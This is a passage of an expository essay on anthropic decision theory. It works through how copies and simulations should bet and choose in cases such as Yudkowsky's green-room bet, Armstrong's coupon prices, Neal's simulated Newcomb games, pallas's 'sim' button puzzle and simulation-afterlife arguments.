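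A copy then wakes in a green room. Eighteen of the 20 copies wake in green rooms if the result is heads, but only two do if it is tails, so her credence in heads rises to 90%. Halfers and thirders agree on this figure because there are 20 copies whatever the digit is. Saying yes now seems to be worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52, or $5.60. If every copy in a green room reasons this way, they all accept a bet that the original person had good reason to refuse.

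The problem persists even when the copies don't care about one another, although Yudkowsky first suspected that this concern caused it. Suppose the copies care only about how many paperclips exist, and a unanimous yes creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. The plan to say yes has an expected value of −1 paperclip in advance, but +0.6 for a copy who has seen green.

The copy's mistake is to combine two steps. She gives heads nine times the weight of tails because nine times as many copies see green after heads. She then treats her own yes as producing the group's entire gain or loss, as does every other copy in a green room, although the experimenter settles the bet only once, however many copies he asks. After heads, 18 copies each count the same $12 gain, and after tails, two copies each count the same $52 loss. Averaged over heads and tails, these amounts add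 up to ½ × 18 × $12 − ½ × 2 × $52, or $56. Dividing by the average of ten copies in green rooms gives $5.60.

A copy can avoid the mistake by giving up either step. If she keeps her credence in heads at 50%, she calculates the original −$20. If she moves to 90%, she can count only her share of the result, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky. Her share is 1/18 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so a yes is worth 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2, or −$2. This is a tenth of −$20 because ten copies are in green rooms on average.

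Yudkowsky's first reaction to Bostrom's idea was "Ewwww". He was more inclined to conclude that a well-designed agent would not update on evidence about which copy it is. But this also troubled him, because he thought such an agent might be unable to reject the hypothesis that it was a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by random fluctuations.

A reader called Psy-Kosh gave a stronger reason to keep the update. His comment, *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, replaces the copies with 20 ordinary people who can discuss their strategy beforehand. Each person draws one marble from a bucket of 20, which contains either 18 green and two red or two green and 18 red. Everyone with a green marble then votes on the same bet. These people know who they are, and a green marble is clearly evidence about the bucket, yet their advance plan still conflicts with their updated estimate,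 as it did for the copies. Yudkowsky accepted the conversion. Anyone who blames the update for the copies' mistake would therefore also have to say that these 20 people should not update on the marbles they draw.

In the discussion of Psy-Kosh's comment, one participant at first thought that the experimenter picks one person at random and asks only that person, and objected that this game has no paradox. Psy-Kosh replied that he meant everyone with a green marble to vote. In the game with one random person, a plan of saying yes on seeing green is worth ½ × 0.9 × $12 − ½ × 0.1 × $52, or +$2.80. The expected value of saying yes is then positive both before and after seeing green, because the number of people who decide no longer varies with the colour of the bucket.

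The conflict also disappears if each copy in a green room makes a separate bet, winning $1 after heads and losing $3 after tails. In advance, accepting has an expected value of ½ × $18 − ½ × $6 = $6 for the group. A copy with 90% credence in heads expects to gain 60 cents from her own bet, so she also accepts.

Refusing to update can be a mistake in this version. *Outlawing Anthropics: Dissolving the Dilemma*, a later online post and discussion, defended keeping the credence at 50%. With that credence, a copy who cares about the whole group can still accept separate bets, because she counts what all the copies would win or lose by accepting. A copy who cares only about herself expects to lose $1 and refuses. Yet if the original person is equally likely to end up in any of the 20 rooms, she expects in advance to gain 30 cents from her own bet (0.45 × $1 − 0.05 × $3). The post's author conceded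 that such a person would want to accept the bet before the experiment and refuse it afterward.

A causal theorist, by contrast, considers only what her own vote changes, given the others' votes. If she expects every other copy in a green room to say yes, her no would veto the bet. She is then a pivotal copy, one whose choice changes the result given what the others do, and +$5.60 correctly measures the effect of her yes. If she expects at least one other copy to say no, her vote has no effect.

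A single copy therefore has no reason to depart from either pattern. When all the copies say yes, each does worse by changing its answer, and when all say no, changing makes no difference. On average, the group is $20 worse off if it settles on yes than if it settles on no. Yudkowsky suggested helping causal agents coordinate with a rule that everyone loses $50 if the answers conflict. Such a fine gives each copy more reason to vote with the others whichever way they are voting, so it would not steer the group to no.

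### Linked choices and the price of a coupon

In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), Stuart Armstrong tried to settle such cases without asking how confident a copy should be about who she is. Identical copies facing the same decision will all choose alike, so Armstrong calls their choices linked. He works out what would happen in each possible world if every copy made a given choice, then weights those results by the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

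His main example is a version of Sleeping Beauty. A machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and two identical people, in separate rooms, if it lands tails. Each person may buy, for £x, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The most a person should pay depends on what she values.

Suppose she values the total winnings of everyone the machine creates. If they all buy, the total is −£x after heads and £2(1 − x) after tails:

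½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive if x is below 2/3, so she should pay up to about 67 pence.

If she values the average winnings, tails counts only once, because two people who each gain £(1 − x) have an average gain of £(1 − x):

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

She should then pay up to 50 pence.

A thirder and a halfer who each consider only their own coupon would pay these prices, since a thirder has a credence of 2/3 in tails and a halfer has a credence of 1/2. But Armstrong's calculation uses the coin's probability of one half both times, so an observer cannot infer a copy's credence from the price she pays without knowing whose winnings the copy counts as resulting from her choice.

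| | Highest price if she counts only her own coupon | Highest price if she counts every copy's coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The price of 4/5 comes from the same mistake that the copies in green rooms make. A thirder who also counts both coupons after tails counts the second copy twice. If everyone pays 75 pence on this reasoning, the group loses an average of 12.5 pence per experiment.

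Armstrong's price for people who value the average also depends on who belongs to the population. Suppose they also care about Ω outsiders who buy no coupons. The average gain after tails is 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω), and the average loss after heads is x/(1 + Ω). The highest acceptable price is therefore 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which rises from 50 pence with no outsiders to almost 65 pence with ten, and approaches 67 pence as the population grows. Halfers have a similar difficulty deciding which beings they might be. Armstrong's method turns that into the question of whom the copies care about, which they may be better able to answer.

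### Copies that care only about themselves

Self-interested copies are a harder case for Armstrong because they have no common goal by which to judge a plan. In 2011 he noticed that their payoffs match those of copies who value the average. A self-interested copy who buys a coupon loses £x after heads and gains £(1 − x) after tails, and she ignores the other copy's gain. Armstrong proposed an axiom that agents should decide alike in two situations with the same worlds, probabilities, linked choices and payoffs. By this axiom, self-interested copies should also pay up to 50 pence for a coupon.

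The commenter Manfred tested the comparison on a game without copies. An organizer tosses a coin and randomly chooses deciders from ten people, one after heads and nine after tails. Saying yes brings $100 after heads and $1,000 after tails, and saying no brings $700 either way. If each decider receives her own payment, then before the toss, always saying yes is worth $455 to each of the ten people and always saying no is worth $350. Armstrong pointed out that people who value the group's average payoff get the same figures. But if a single payment goes to a charity that all ten support, always saying yes is worth $550 and always saying no is worth $700. In every version, people who learn that they are deciders have 90% credence in tails, but they should say yes only if there is a payment for each decider rather than one for the whole group.

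The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a harder problem for the 50-pence price. The person created after heads is in Room 1, and the two created after tails are in Rooms 1 and 2. Suppose a self-interested copy learns that she is in Room 1 and can buy a ticket that pays £1 after heads. Armstrong replied that the most she would pay depends on when she decides. Before learning her room, she would commit to paying up to 67 pence in Room 1, because after tails there is only an even chance that she will be the one paying. After learning it, she knows that she would lose the full price after tails, so she will pay only 50 pence. Armstrong concluded that learning her room changes what she cares about as well as what she knows. If she abandons her earlier commitment, someone could offer her a series of trades that she would accept one by one but that together would lose her money.

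Dai thought the later price led to absurd results in everyday cases. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin and tells 99 of 100 strangers how it landed, but tells the other the opposite. A stranger who hears "heads" should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But by Dai's reading of Armstrong's rule, she should average only over people who might be her, those who heard "heads". Their average result is a gain of $1 minus the price if the coin landed heads and a loss of the price if it landed tails, so she would pay no more than 50 cents.

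Armstrong answered that averaging over all 100 strangers gives 99 cents. Dai replied that Armstrong had not averaged over everyone in the Room 1 case, and that doing so would give 67 pence instead of 50. Armstrong's last public answer was that the calculation must account for the message "heads" being much more common when the coin has landed heads. That is sensible advice for the strangers, but it means updating on what one has heard, and the 50-pence price was calculated without that update.

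When Armstrong revised the theory in 2017, he no longer gave self-interested copies a single answer. Call the two people the machine might create Beauty and Snow. Tails produces both, and heads produces one of them at random. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she does not mind what Snow loses in a heads world without Beauty. Her coupon is worth:

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

She should pay up to 67 pence. If she instead identifies with whoever has her psychology, she cares about the one person in the heads world, whichever body that person has, and she should pay up to 50 pence. Armstrong treated both as legitimate forms of selfishness. People rarely have to choose between them in ordinary life, because they do not usually have to ask how much they care about a world in which an identical person exists in their place.

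A causal theorist could object that the linking tacitly assumes evidential decision theory (EDT). Armstrong defended it by arguing that some beliefs about linked choices are self-fulfilling. If two identical agents both believe that they will choose alike, they will reason from that belief in the same way and so choose alike. If they both believe that they will choose differently, they will still reason in the same way and choose alike, so their belief will be false. An agent following Armstrong's theory accepts the self-fulfilling belief about itself and any other agent who also accepts it, even one who is not an exact copy.

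A causal theorist can agree that the belief is true but deny that one agent's choice causes the other's, and Lewis made the same denial about his two prisoners. Armstrong's stronger argument is that anyone who expected to be copied would want her copies to treat their choices as linked. The argument works best for copies with a common ancestor and a shared interest, and less well for strangers.

### Many simulations, one of them read at random

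The simulations in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem all want the original to get as much money as possible. The calculation for a single simulation extends easily to many simulations if the predictor bases its prediction on only one. Suppose the predictor runs N simulations, picks one at random, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if that simulation takes one box. There are N + 1 players, and each gives equal credence to being any of them.

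- With probability 1/(N + 1), she is the original, and taking one box costs $1,000.
- With probability N/(N + 1), she is a simulation. The predictor then has a 1/N chance of reading her choice, and if it does, taking one box gains the original $1,000,000.

The gain that CDT assigns to taking one box is therefore:

[−$1,000 + N × (1/N) × $1,000,000] ÷ (N + 1) = $999,000 ÷ (N + 1)

This comes to $499,500 with one simulation, $90,818 with ten, about $998 with 1,000, and $1 with 998,999, but it never reaches zero. The player is always equally likely to be the original or the simulation that the predictor reads, and a thousand times as much money depends on that simulation's choice as on the original's. She doesn't need to know what the other players will do.

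An evidential theorist who is certain that all the players will choose alike calculates a gain of $999,000 for any N, while a causal theorist calculates that amount divided equally among the players. Both recommend taking one box, so in this game it makes little difference whether a copy regards the others' choices as linked to hers.

Equal credence among the copies matters more as the number of simulations grows, and so does Weatherson's complaint that symmetry does not justify precise, equal credences. With one simulation, CDT favours taking one box if the player's credence in being the simulation is above about 0.1%. But if she believes she has an even chance of being the original however many simulations the predictor runs, taking one box is worth ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × (1/N) × $1,000,000, where N is the number of simulations. This is negative when N is above 1,000.

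### Three simulations and a majority vote

Neal considered a predictor who combines the choices of several simulations. A predictor who cannot measure a brain exactly might add randomness to represent what it doesn't know, and the majority of several runs would then be a better guide than a single run. Repeating the simulation would be pointless if it always gave the same result. Neal asked what would happen if the players deliberately randomized, for example by tossing coins, and each simulation made its own random choice. He did not analyse accidental differences, such as a distraction at a crucial moment.

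In his example, the predictor runs three simulations and fills the opaque box if at least two of them take one box. Suppose the original and all three simulations take one box with probability p. The probability q that the opaque box is full is the probability that exactly two simulations take one box plus the probability that all three do:

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The original's expected winnings are:

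$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

Neal found that expected winnings are greatest when p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes roughly once in 6,000 times. They are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if all four players always took one box. Randomizing gains about 17 cents on average from the transparent box and loses only about eight cents from the opaque box, because one simulation that takes both boxes does no harm unless another does too. Nozick's predictor would have left the opaque box empty for a player it expected to randomize, but Neal's predictor only counts how its simulations chose.

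The players can reach the same probability from the inside. Each has a one in four chance of being the original, who loses $1,000 by taking one box, and a three in four chance of being a simulation. A simulation is pivotal only if the other two split, with one taking one box and the other taking both. That happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so the gain from taking one box is:

−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

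At Neal's value of p this is zero, and a player has no reason to regret either choice her randomizing produces. He also showed that the value is stable. If all the players were slightly more likely to take one box, each would do better by taking both, and if they were slightly less likely, each would do better by taking one.

The same equation has another stable solution. If nobody else ever takes one box, the other two simulations never split, so no simulation is pivotal. The second term is then zero, and the only effect of taking one box is a one in four chance of giving up $1,000. Each player therefore does best by taking both boxes, and the original leaves with $1,000.

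| Probability that each of the others takes one box | Chance that the other two simulations split | CDT's gain from taking one box | Original's expected winnings if all four use this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −$250 | $1,000 |
| 0.000167 | 1 in 3,000 | $0 | $999.92 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $374,750 | $500,500 |
| 0.99 | 1.98% | $14,600 | $999,712 |
| 0.999833 | 1 in 3,000 | $0 | $1,000,000.08 |
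| 1 | 0 | −$250 | $1,000,000 |

Always taking one box is almost the best plan, but it is not stable. A player who is certain that the others will all take one box knows that the million is safe whatever she does, so under CDT she should take both. Universal two-boxing is more stable, since each player's best response to it is to take both boxes too.

With three simulations, a player still needs great confidence to stay in that pattern, because she does better by taking one box if she thinks each of the others has even a one in 5,000 chance of doing so. Two-boxing is supported by a wider range of beliefs as the number of simulations grows, because a tie among the others requires more of them to take one box. With 101 simulations and the same majority rule, a causal theorist should take both boxes whenever she thinks each of the others has less than about a 30% chance of taking one box, assuming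 that they randomize separately. If the predictor instead read one of those 101 simulations at random, under CDT she should take one box whatever she believed about the others. The rule for combining the copies' choices therefore affects what CDT recommends at least as much as the number of copies does.

The benefit of randomizing also grows with the number of simulations. Neal's gain is only eight cents because three simulations leave little room for error. With 101, the best plan is to take one box only about 70% of the time. A majority of the simulations will still almost certainly take one box, and the original gains more than $280 over the million.

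Neal thinks these results refute the idea that the original and the simulations should count as one person who must make a single choice. He suspects that this idea lies behind some arguments for one-boxing even where the predictor uses no simulation. The example does show that the players can do better if their actions sometimes differ. But Neal assumes that a player expects the others to use the same probability p as she does, or at least that her uncertainty about theirs is centred on hers. Someone who treats the copies as one decision-maker could reply that they all made a single decision about p and carried it out with separate coins.

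That assumption matters if all the players start by two-boxing. A player who treats the others' probabilities as fixed at zero has no reason to change her own, but one who believes that all four will settle on the same probability can compare the entries in the table's last column, and she will choose 0.99983. Separate causal theorists can thus keep to Neal's best plan, but they may never arrive at it. Game theorists have proved general results about when separate choices can sustain the best advance plan.

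### Three ways in which copies might be independent

Discussions of these games often say that copies choose independently. This can mean that the copies are causally separate, that their choices are statistically independent, or that they are free to choose differently. Copies can be independent in one of these senses but not the others.

Two copies are causally separate if neither one's choice affects the other's. That is true of the copies in sealed rooms, the players in Neal's games and Lewis's two prisoners. A simulation's choice affects what the original wins, but not whether the original takes one box or two. CDT requires only this kind of separation to treat the other copies' choices as given.

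Two choices are statistically independent for a player if learning one would not change the probability she gives to the other. This depends partly on what she already knows. Neal illustrates this with two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who face a prisoner's dilemma with Lewis's payoffs. If Alice knows exactly what fraction of people like them cooperate, and that each decides separately, she learns nothing more about Sue's choice from her own. If she doesn't know the fraction, her choice is a small piece of evidence about it, and so about Sue's choice.

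Neal calculates how much evidence of this kind Alice needs before EDT stops favoring cooperation. Suppose she has the equivalent of having seen ten such people, five of whom cooperated. Cooperating herself would raise her estimate of the chance that Sue cooperates from 1/2 to 6/11, and refusing would lower it to 5/11. A difference of 1/11 in the chance of a million dollars is worth about $91,000, so under EDT she should cooperate at a cost of $1,000. This remains true until she has the equivalent of about 1,000 observations, evenly divided, when her own choice changes her estimate too little to justify the $1,000.

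Copies are free to choose differently, in the sense relevant here, if one could accept an offer that another refuses. *Outlawing Anthropics: Dissolving the Dilemma* argued that exact copies in rooms of the same colour do not have this freedom. Nothing passes between the rooms, but each copy runs the same decision procedure on the same information, so there is no possible world in which they answer differently. On this view, a copy who asks what would happen if she alone said no is considering something that cannot occur. Neal uses "free" in a more ordinary sense, in which people are free if they can think again and reach a different conclusion. Exact copies can be free in that way too, although they will all change their minds together.

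| | Does one copy's choice affect another's? | Is one copy's choice evidence of another's? | Can their choices differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies running one deterministic procedure on the same information | No | Yes, conclusive evidence | No |
| An original and a slightly inaccurate simulation | No | Yes, strong evidence | Yes, but rarely |
| Copies who toss separate coins with a probability they all know | No | No | Yes |
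| Copies who toss separate coins with a shared probability they do not know | No | Yes, usually weak evidence | Yes |

EDT and CDT give the same advice to copies who toss separate coins with a known probability, because one copy's result is then neither evidence about another's nor a cause of it. The theories can disagree in the other three cases. Exact copies are the hardest case for CDT. Under CDT, each copy holds the others' answers fixed and compares what she would cause by saying yes with what she would cause by saying no, so she must consider at least one situation in which the copies disagree, which exact copies never do. Causal theorists accept this, arguing that people often learn what an act would cause by imagining a situation that will never arise. Armstrong's method avoids such situations by comparing only worlds in which all the copies agree, but it gives each copy credit for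 choices she does not cause.

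## Choices that bring self-interested duplicates into existence

In *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a puzzle that a user called pallas posted on the forum LessWrong, the original decides whether any copies will exist. In the games discussed so far, nobody's choice affected the number of copies. The post dates from 2014 or earlier, since a follow-up appeared on 1 January 2015.

A woman stands at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer simulates 1,000 identical copies of her. Each copy stands at what seems to be the same computer and knows the same rules, but a copy's buttons don't create anyone. No player can tell whether she is the original or a copy, and each values only her own payoff.

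| | Payoff to the original | Payoff to a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "sim" | 1 | 0.2 |
| Presses "not sim" | 0.9 | 0.1 |

One reader objected that identical agents cannot value outcomes differently. Pallas then restated the puzzle in money, so that the original gets $10 or $9 and a copy gets $2 or $1. Every player has the same goal of ending the game with as much money as possible in her own hand.

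### Two theories at the buttons

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends pressing "sim". The original and each copy would gain 0.1 by pressing it, so the player doesn't need to know which of them she is. If she is the original, pressing it also creates 1,000 people, but she doesn't care about them.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the player first supposes that she presses "sim". Identical players in the same situation will press the same button, so the original has pressed it too and there are 1,001 players. Her credence in being the original is then 1/1,001. Halfers and thirders agree on this figure, because her supposition settles how many copies there are. Pressing "sim" is worth:

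(1 + 1,000 × 0.2) ÷ 1,001 ≈ 0.20

If she instead supposes that she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and she gets 0.9. EDT therefore recommends "not sim" by a wide margin.

The number of copies hardly matters to this verdict. Even with only one copy, pressing "sim" is worth (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6, which is less than 0.9. EDT would favour "sim" only if the player would still be more than 87.5% confident that she was the original after pressing it.

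One commenter thought the evidential calculation was circular, because the player's choice depends on how likely she is to be a copy, which depends on her choice. Another replied that the player can work out the odds separately for each button, as above, and then compare the two results.

Suppose the original makes up her mind the day before, when she knows who she is. "Sim" will bring her 1 and "not sim" 0.9, so under both theories she should plan on "sim". An evidential theorist will want to abandon that plan when she reaches the buttons, because she is no longer sure who she is, although she has learned nothing new about the rules or the payoffs.

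This reversal can cost her money. In the dollar version, she would pay 50 cents the day before to bind herself to "sim", since $9.50 is better than $9. At the buttons, she would pay $5 to be released, because the $4 left after pressing "not sim" is better than the $2.01 she now expects from "sim". She leaves with $3.50 when she could have had $10. If she foresees the second offer, she can refuse the first, but she leaves with only $9 unless she can bind herself irrevocably.

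### Better news that benefits nobody

A participant in the discussion suspected that choosing "not sim" was a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of several groups reverses in the combined data. The payoffs fit this description, because originals and copies both do better with "sim", but nearly everyone who presses "sim" is a copy, and copies do badly whatever they press. The average payoff is therefore about 0.2 among people who press "sim" and 0.9 among those who press "not sim".

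Yet nobody benefits when the original presses "not sim". She loses 0.1, and the copies, who would have received 0.2 each, never exist. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an original who follows EDT ends up richer than one who follows CDT.

The button puzzle therefore separates two reasons for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is both the better news and the best advance plan. In the button puzzle, "not sim" is the better news, but "sim" is the plan the original would choose for herself. Someone who takes one box because she would have planned to do so can consistently press "sim", but someone who takes it because her choice is evidence of a full box should press "not sim" or explain why such evidence counts only in Newcomb's problem.

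One commenter defended pressing "sim" with an analogy. If somebody erased the strongest evidence of global warming from everyone's mind, people would think a catastrophe less likely, but the risk would be the same. Similarly, pressing "sim" lowers what the original expects to receive without making her any worse off.

An evidential theorist can answer that the player at the buttons has no special concern for the original. She cares about herself, and if she presses "sim", she is almost certainly one of the people with a low payoff. Another participant strengthened this point by replacing the copies' small reward with a horrible punishment. Suppose a copy gets −100 for pressing "sim" and −101 for "not sim". Pressing "sim" is now worth about −99.9 under EDT. CDT still recommends it, because a copy can't change the fact that she is a copy, and pressing "sim" makes her punishment slightly milder.

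Many people would hesitate to press "sim" in that version. Some of this reluctance may be moral, since the original would be creating 1,000 victims for a gain of 0.1, but in the puzzle the player cares only about herself. Her only remaining reason to hesitate is the fear that she will turn out to be a victim. A causal theorist would say this fear gives her reason to dread the result but not to press the other button.

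Supporters of the evidential answer sometimes said that the player's choice "influences" which agent she has been all along. This is harder to accept in a variant that pallas proposed, where the computer runs the simulations a year later and each copy believes it is still the earlier year. Pressing "not sim" would then be excellent evidence of the date, and pallas asked whether the player could "choose" what year it is. An evidential theorist can reply that she learns the date from her choice without changing it, but she then has to explain why she should give up 0.1 for that information.

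### Self-interest before and after copying

The case for "sim" as the best advance plan assumes that the woman who makes the plan will still be the original after the copies are made. The commenter who made the global-warming analogy pointed out that this assumption depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If physical continuity matters, the woman who plans on "sim" will receive 1, and the copies are other people. If psychological continuity is enough, each copy has as good a claim as the original to be the person who made the plan. The woman should then avoid pressing "sim", even if the original and the copies will each know afterwards which one they are.

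Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness, one concerned with a person's body and the other with her psychology, divide in the same way. Someone with the psychological kind might plan as if she had a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of continuing as a copy. She would then plan to press "not sim", and would have no reason to change her mind when she faced the buttons.

Other participants tried to remove the conflict by changing what the copies want. Suppose D wants to be king of the universe and is about to enter a copying machine. If his goal is "I am king", his copy D2 will want to be king himself. One commenter suggested that D first rewrite the goal as "D is king", so that D2 will work for D. In the button puzzle, this approach would produce copies who care only about the original's payoff, so the original could press "sim" with everyone's approval. The same commenter recognized that if D might find himself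 to be D2 when he leaves the machine, he may have arranged to serve someone else.

Copying can also make a person's self-interest beforehand conflict with her self-interest afterwards when the copies know who they are. A comment on *The iless eye*, an online post about what to expect when one is copied, describes a person who will become two people, labelled A and B at random. If A pushes a button, A is tortured; otherwise, B is. Suppose A's torture would last ten minutes and B's eleven. Beforehand, the person has an even chance of becoming either one, so she expects five minutes of torture if A will push the button and five and a half if A will not. She therefore wants A to push it. But once A knows that she is A, she can avoid torture entirely by not pushing it.

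A changes her mind because she learns which person she is, while the woman at the computer changes hers because she no longer knows which person she is.

The commenter offered the torture case as an argument against subjective anticipation, the idea that someone facing duplication should expect to experience one particular copy's future. The writer of another comment on the post rejected the even odds, expecting with certainty to be the original and with equal certainty to be the copy, since both would remember having expected it. On that view, the woman planning to press "sim" cannot work out her prospects by asking how likely she is to become each player.

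One participant in pallas's discussion distinguished the probability of being a particular person from how much that person exists. Making more copies lowers the probability that someone is any given copy, but it does not make that copy exist any less. The participant's usual rule was to choose the plan best for whoever one probably is. In the button puzzle, this rule has no fixed person to apply to, because who the player probably is depends on the plan. Treating all the copies' choices as one choice does not help without an answer to the participant's further question, "best outcome for whom?"

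If the players all valued the total payoff, the answer would be easy, since "sim" brings 201 and "not sim" only 0.9.

### Copies who should press the other button

In pallas's puzzle, "sim" is better for both the original and the copies. Two participants thought the game would be more interesting if the copies did better with "not sim". For example, a copy could get 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim", while the original's payoffs stay the same.

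Under CDT, the button the player should press now depends on whether she is the original or a copy, and whichever button she settles on, she has a reason to press the other. If she is sure she will press "sim", she is almost certainly a copy, and a copy should press "not sim". If she is sure she will press "not sim", she must be the original, and the original should press "sim".

One participant expected this game to have a solution in which the players randomize. A causal theorist is indifferent between the buttons when her credence in being the original is one half. Suppose each player uses her own random device and presses "sim" with probability s.

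- A halfer's credence in being the original is (1 − s) + s/1,001, which equals one half when s is about 0.5005.
- A thirder's credence is 1/(1 + 1,000s), which equals one half when s is 0.001.

The halfer therefore presses "sim" about half the time, and the thirder one time in a thousand. They disagree here because neither knows whether the original's random device has produced any copies.

The Evil Genie Puzzle, which Chris Leong posted on LessWrong on 25 July 2018, is similarly circular. A genie who can predict people's choices lets someone wish either for a perfect life or to be pelted with eggs. If the genie predicted that she would wish for the perfect life, it has made clones of her who face the same offer and will suffer. Leong argued that she will regret either wish. If she asks for the eggs, she can infer that there are no clones and that she could have had the perfect life. If she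 asks for the perfect life, she can infer that she is probably a clone.

Whether the second regret is reasonable depends on what a clone's request can still change. If asking for the eggs would have spared her the worse suffering, she chose badly by asking for the perfect life, as in the reversed button game. If the clones suffer equally whatever they ask for, she may regret being a clone, but she has no reason to regret her choice. In that case, asking for the perfect life helps the original and harms nobody, and CDT recommends it for the same reason it recommends "sim".

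The two cases also differ in whether the choice causes the duplicates to exist. Pressing "sim" creates copies, but the genie has already made its clones, or decided not to, before the wish. If the original cared about her duplicates' suffering, CDT would give her a reason not to press "sim" but no reason to ask for the eggs. EDT treats the two cases alike, because either choice is equally good evidence that the duplicates exist.

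In a later discussion, a commenter reproduced the puzzle's main difficulty without clones, predictions or lost memories. An experimenter puts ten selfish people to sleep and wakes one at random. If that person presses button 1, she gets a mild shock and everyone goes home. If she presses button 2, she gets a candy bar, and the experimenter wakes the other nine in separate rooms. For them, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. The shock is as unpleasant as the candy is pleasant, and everyone knows the rules.

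If the candy counts as 1 and the shock as −1, a plan for everyone to press button 1 is worth −0.1 to each sleeper. A plan for everyone to press button 2 is worth 1/10 − 9/10, or −0.8. All ten would therefore agree beforehand to press button 1. But a person who wakes and trusts the others to keep the agreement knows that she is the first, and that she can get the candy by pressing button 2.

Leong replied that a sleeper cannot infer just from pressing button 1 that she was first to wake, as she could if the ten were copies who always chose alike. The commenter accepted this difference and compared the game to a prisoner's dilemma. There is also a stronger reason to keep the agreement than to follow a plan to ask the genie for eggs, because each of the ten sleepers might have been among those who woke later, so keeping the agreement protects her own prospects. In contrast, the genie's original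 was never going to become a clone, unless psychological continuity is enough to make her one.

### Simulated people with an afterlife

In the button puzzle, EDT recommends against creating copies because their payoffs are low. If the payoffs were high enough, EDT would recommend creating them for the same selfish reason. A reader of pallas's post asked whether humanity should commit to simulating its ancestors and giving them a pleasant afterlife, since the commitment would seem to make it more likely that we will have one ourselves. The reader suspected a flaw in this argument but could not identify it.

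By November 2015, *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, another LessWrong post, had set out such an argument in numbered steps. It starts from Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilizations like ours survive long enough to simulate their ancestors, almost none of those able to do so choose to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Humanity's decision about whether to run such simulations is evidence about the second claim. We should become more confident that we are in a simulation if we are heading towards making them, and less confident if we are heading away from it, through extinction or laws against them.

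Many people would like an afterlife, especially one that reunites them with those they love. The people running a simulation could provide one while keeping the simulated world otherwise nearly identical to ours. The argument concludes that working to create simulated people with an afterlife should raise our confidence that we are such people ourselves. The title refers to Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen whom to save. Some of his followers looked to their own conduct for signs that they were among the chosen.

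Suppose an ordinary life is worth 1, a life followed by an afterlife is worth 10, and everyone who supports the project gives up 0.1. If support led to 1,000 simulated people for each original, the expected value of supporting the project under EDT would be (0.9 + 1,000 × 9.9)/1,001, or about 9.9, against 1 for doing nothing. Under CDT, a selfish person loses 0.1 by supporting the project, whether she is an original or simulated. If she is an original, the project gives an afterlife only to other people, and if she is simulated, the people running her world have already decided whether she will have one.

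These figures exaggerate the evidence because they assume that one person's support shows for certain what every civilization does. Her choice is only slight evidence of what humanity will do, and what humanity does is uncertain evidence of what other civilizations have done.

Critics in a related online discussion raised the causal objection that our world is either simulated or not, and that being uncertain about it gives nobody the power to change it. A defender of the idea granted that no individual can change her own status, but argued that all the versions of a person will make the same major decisions, so people who decide to build simulations belong to a population that contains more simulated people. A critic answered that copies of historical people would be imperfect, so the originals might decide differently. The defender thought the copies needed to agree with the originals only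 on large questions, such as whether to support the project.

Pointing out that the decision has no effect on who is simulated does not settle the dispute, because the defender already accepts this. A selfish evidential theorist may still welcome the decision as good news, just as she takes one box after the predictor has filled it. The causal objection does show that the project can give an afterlife only to the new people it creates.

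A more damaging objection is that creating copies may be evidence of being the original. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, but denies that running simulations ourselves must increase the odds. In the button puzzle, for example, deciding to press "sim" is evidence of being a copy, but a player who then watched her computer create 1,000 people would know that she was the original, because the copies' computers create nobody.

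The same could be true of whole civilizations if simulations within simulations are rare. Suppose someone thinks her civilization is equally likely to be simulated or unsimulated, and that 90% of unsimulated civilizations like hers would succeed in running simulations but only 10% of simulated ones would. If hers succeeds, her credence that it is simulated should fall from 50% to 10%. The afterlife argument therefore works only if deciding to build simulations is stronger evidence of being simulated than succeeding is of being unsimulated, or if simulated people run simulations about as often as unsimulated people do.

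Another reader of pallas's post objected that the project would be cruel. The builders would have to reproduce the real world's suffering, which they could otherwise leave out, to keep the simulated people from recognizing their situation. The reader who had raised the idea called this by far the strongest argument against it, but noted that a moral objection would not persuade someone who cared only about her own experience.

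Selfish people might have a different reason not to create simulations. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* argues that anyone deciding whether to create simulation technologies must consider the risk that doing so would end our own world, if it is simulated. This risk is a reason to doubt that the technologies have positive expected value. If building simulations would prompt whoever runs our world to switch it off, it would shorten the builders' own lives, and a causal theorist would have to count that against building them.

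## Short-lived and long-lived copies, 2016 to 2026

Shutting down a simulated world would end everyone in it, just as a predictor may end a single simulation after the simulation has chosen its boxes. A copy's lifespan could affect its choice by changing what it stands to gain, how confident it should be that it is the original, or what options it has.

### Copies with nothing to gain

If every copy wants only the original's money, a copy's lifespan has no effect on the payoff. In Neal's game with one simulation, causal decision theory (CDT) favours taking one box by $499,500, and that figure depends only on what the original receives. The simulation's choice has the same effect on the box whether the simulation vanishes a second later or lives for another 50 years. Even a copy that cares about its own survival can ignore it when choosing if the predictor will end the copy's life at the same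 time whatever it chooses.

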